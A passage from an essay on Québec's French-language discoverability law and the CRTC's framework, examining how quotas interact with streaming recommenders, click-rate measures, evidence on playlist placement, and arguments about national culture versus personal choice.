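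The film now has twenty-one times as many clicks as before, which is what the legislators wanted. But its overall click rate has fallen to 2,100 out of 101,000, or about 2.1 per cent. In every row that the rule doesn't cover, a simple system that ranks films by this rate would put it below any film with a rate of 3 per cent. People like the first 1,000, who were quite likely to enjoy the film, would then be less likely to see it in those rows.

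A personalised system, by contrast, would keep recommending French films to people who clicked on the required ones and recommend fewer to people who didn't. As with the opera listener, skipping one required film also lowers the scores of similar films that aren't required. A required row could therefore lead uninterested people to see more French works in that row and fewer everywhere else.

Low click rates are likely when a service shows the same works to everyone, as happened with the cultural programmes that German editors recommended.

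Engineers can prevent much of this harm. They could exclude responses to required placements from the training data, although the system would then learn nothing from people who unexpectedly liked the film. A better method would be to compare the film with other titles shown in the same position. If the average title at the top of everyone's page gets a click rate of 1.5 per cent and the film gets 2 per cent, the system should raise its estimate of the film.

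Required exposure can help a work, just as exploration helped little-seen videos when Su and colleagues reserved places for them. But their system was designed to find videos that people wanted, and it could stop promoting those that failed. A service under a quota has to keep filling the places however people respond, and a cautious company will fill them with a few well-known names, so a French-language quota may do nothing for an unknown singer from Rimouski.

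The choice of measure also affects this. The CRTC suggests click rates as one possible measure. Suppose 5,000 enthusiasts visit a separate section for French films and 10 per cent of them click on our film. The film gets 500 clicks there, compared with 2,000 from the home page, but its click rate is five times as high. A service that wanted to report a high click rate would have a reason to move the film back into a separate section, even though the CRTC wants it moved out of such sections.

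The CRTC cannot order a specific algorithm, but it could still address this by asking each service to explain whether users' responses to required placements affect its other recommendations, and to report how often it shows the same works in places where no rule applies. If that figure fell after the rule came in, the regulator would know that the recommender was counteracting the rule.

### Do such rules change what people watch or hear?

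There is no evidence yet on whether Québec's law or the CRTC's framework changes people's habits, because both leave the most important duties to later rules. VRT's taste scores rose, but the review in Flanders had no comparison group, so it can't show whether such requirements change habits.

The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel studied what happened when Spotify added songs to its largest playlists and later removed them. A place on Today's Top Hits, which then had about 18.5 million followers, gave a song almost 20 million extra streams. This is strong evidence that placement changes what people hear. It is weaker evidence that placement changes taste, since many people leave a playlist running while they do something else, and the songs were already hits or likely hits.

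Older radio quotas are a poor guide to discoverability laws for streaming. Canadian stations have had to play a minimum share of Canadian music since 1971, and because radio listeners can't skip a song without changing the station, a quota for what a station plays is very nearly a quota for what its listeners hear. Streaming listeners can skip individual songs, and the recommender records the skips as feedback.

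Québec has an unusual opportunity to test whether people keep seeking out French-language works after a service stops promoting them. Its substitute agreements last up to four years, and one of them could include an experiment. A service could show a random half of its users in Québec a prominent row of French-language works, and mix the same works into ordinary recommendations for the other half. Because both groups would be shown these works, the service could still argue that it was meeting the Act's aims. After a year, it would stop promoting them to a random part of each group. Six months later, the ministry would compare how many people in each of the four resulting groups were still seeking out works in French. The experiment would cost the service very little, and the result would be useful to governments considering such a law.

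### National culture and personal choice

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for protection. French speakers are a small minority in North America, and Mathieu Lacombe, then Québec's culture minister, said when introducing the bill that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes." The way recommenders learn partly supports this worry. Netflix's improved recommender barely helped the least-played half of the catalogue. A work in a small language may stay in that half because few people have seen it, even if many would like it, so its low play count is weak evidence that people don't want it.

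This argument justifies giving such works a fair trial, but a permanent quota needs further reasons. The preamble to Québec's Act gives some, including preserving the language and the influence of cultural content on young people's development and their attachment to the Québec nation. People who distrust companies that shape taste may also distrust a government that wants to do so, especially as ministers can decide by regulation which works qualify. The usual objection to paternalism applies here too, except that the state may be serving its own interests as well as the listener's.

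Protecting national culture or a language is also a different aim from promoting discovery. Québec's Act covers French-language works from anywhere, while the federal rules cover Canadian works in several languages. A Paris rapper could therefore qualify only under Québec's Act, and a Montréal band that sings in English only under the federal rules. Neither depends on whether a work is new to the listener. A teenager in Montréal who plays only American pop might discover a great deal through a French-language quota, but a retired teacher who has loved Québec's singer-songwriters for fifty years would mostly get more of the kind of music she already knows. The quota would also leave fewer places in both listeners' recommendations for a record from Mali in a language other than French.

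None of these rules bans a work or dictates what artists make. Canada's Broadcasting Act also requires the regulator to respect the creative and programming independence of broadcasters and online services. But works that meet the official definition get more visibility and money, which gives a bilingual songwriter a reason to write in one language. Services can also argue that arranging works is a form of expression, as it is for a bookseller or a festival director. That argument is more convincing for a page arranged by editors than for one optimised for watch time, though many pages combine both.

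Under placement rules, viewers can still scroll past the promoted works. Consumption targets could put more pressure on viewers, because a service that must reach a certain share of viewing has an incentive to make other works harder to find. The CRTC lists viewing and listening targets among the commitments services might make, but these would be best used cautiously. Québec's Act creates a right to discover works in French but doesn't give users a right to turn off the resulting recommendations.

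The CRTC also suggests letting people filter their recommendations, for instance to find works originally in French. The filter would not help people who never think to use it, but it would make the behaviour of those who do easier to interpret. If a listener asks for French songs and then skips one, they have probably rejected the song rather than the language.
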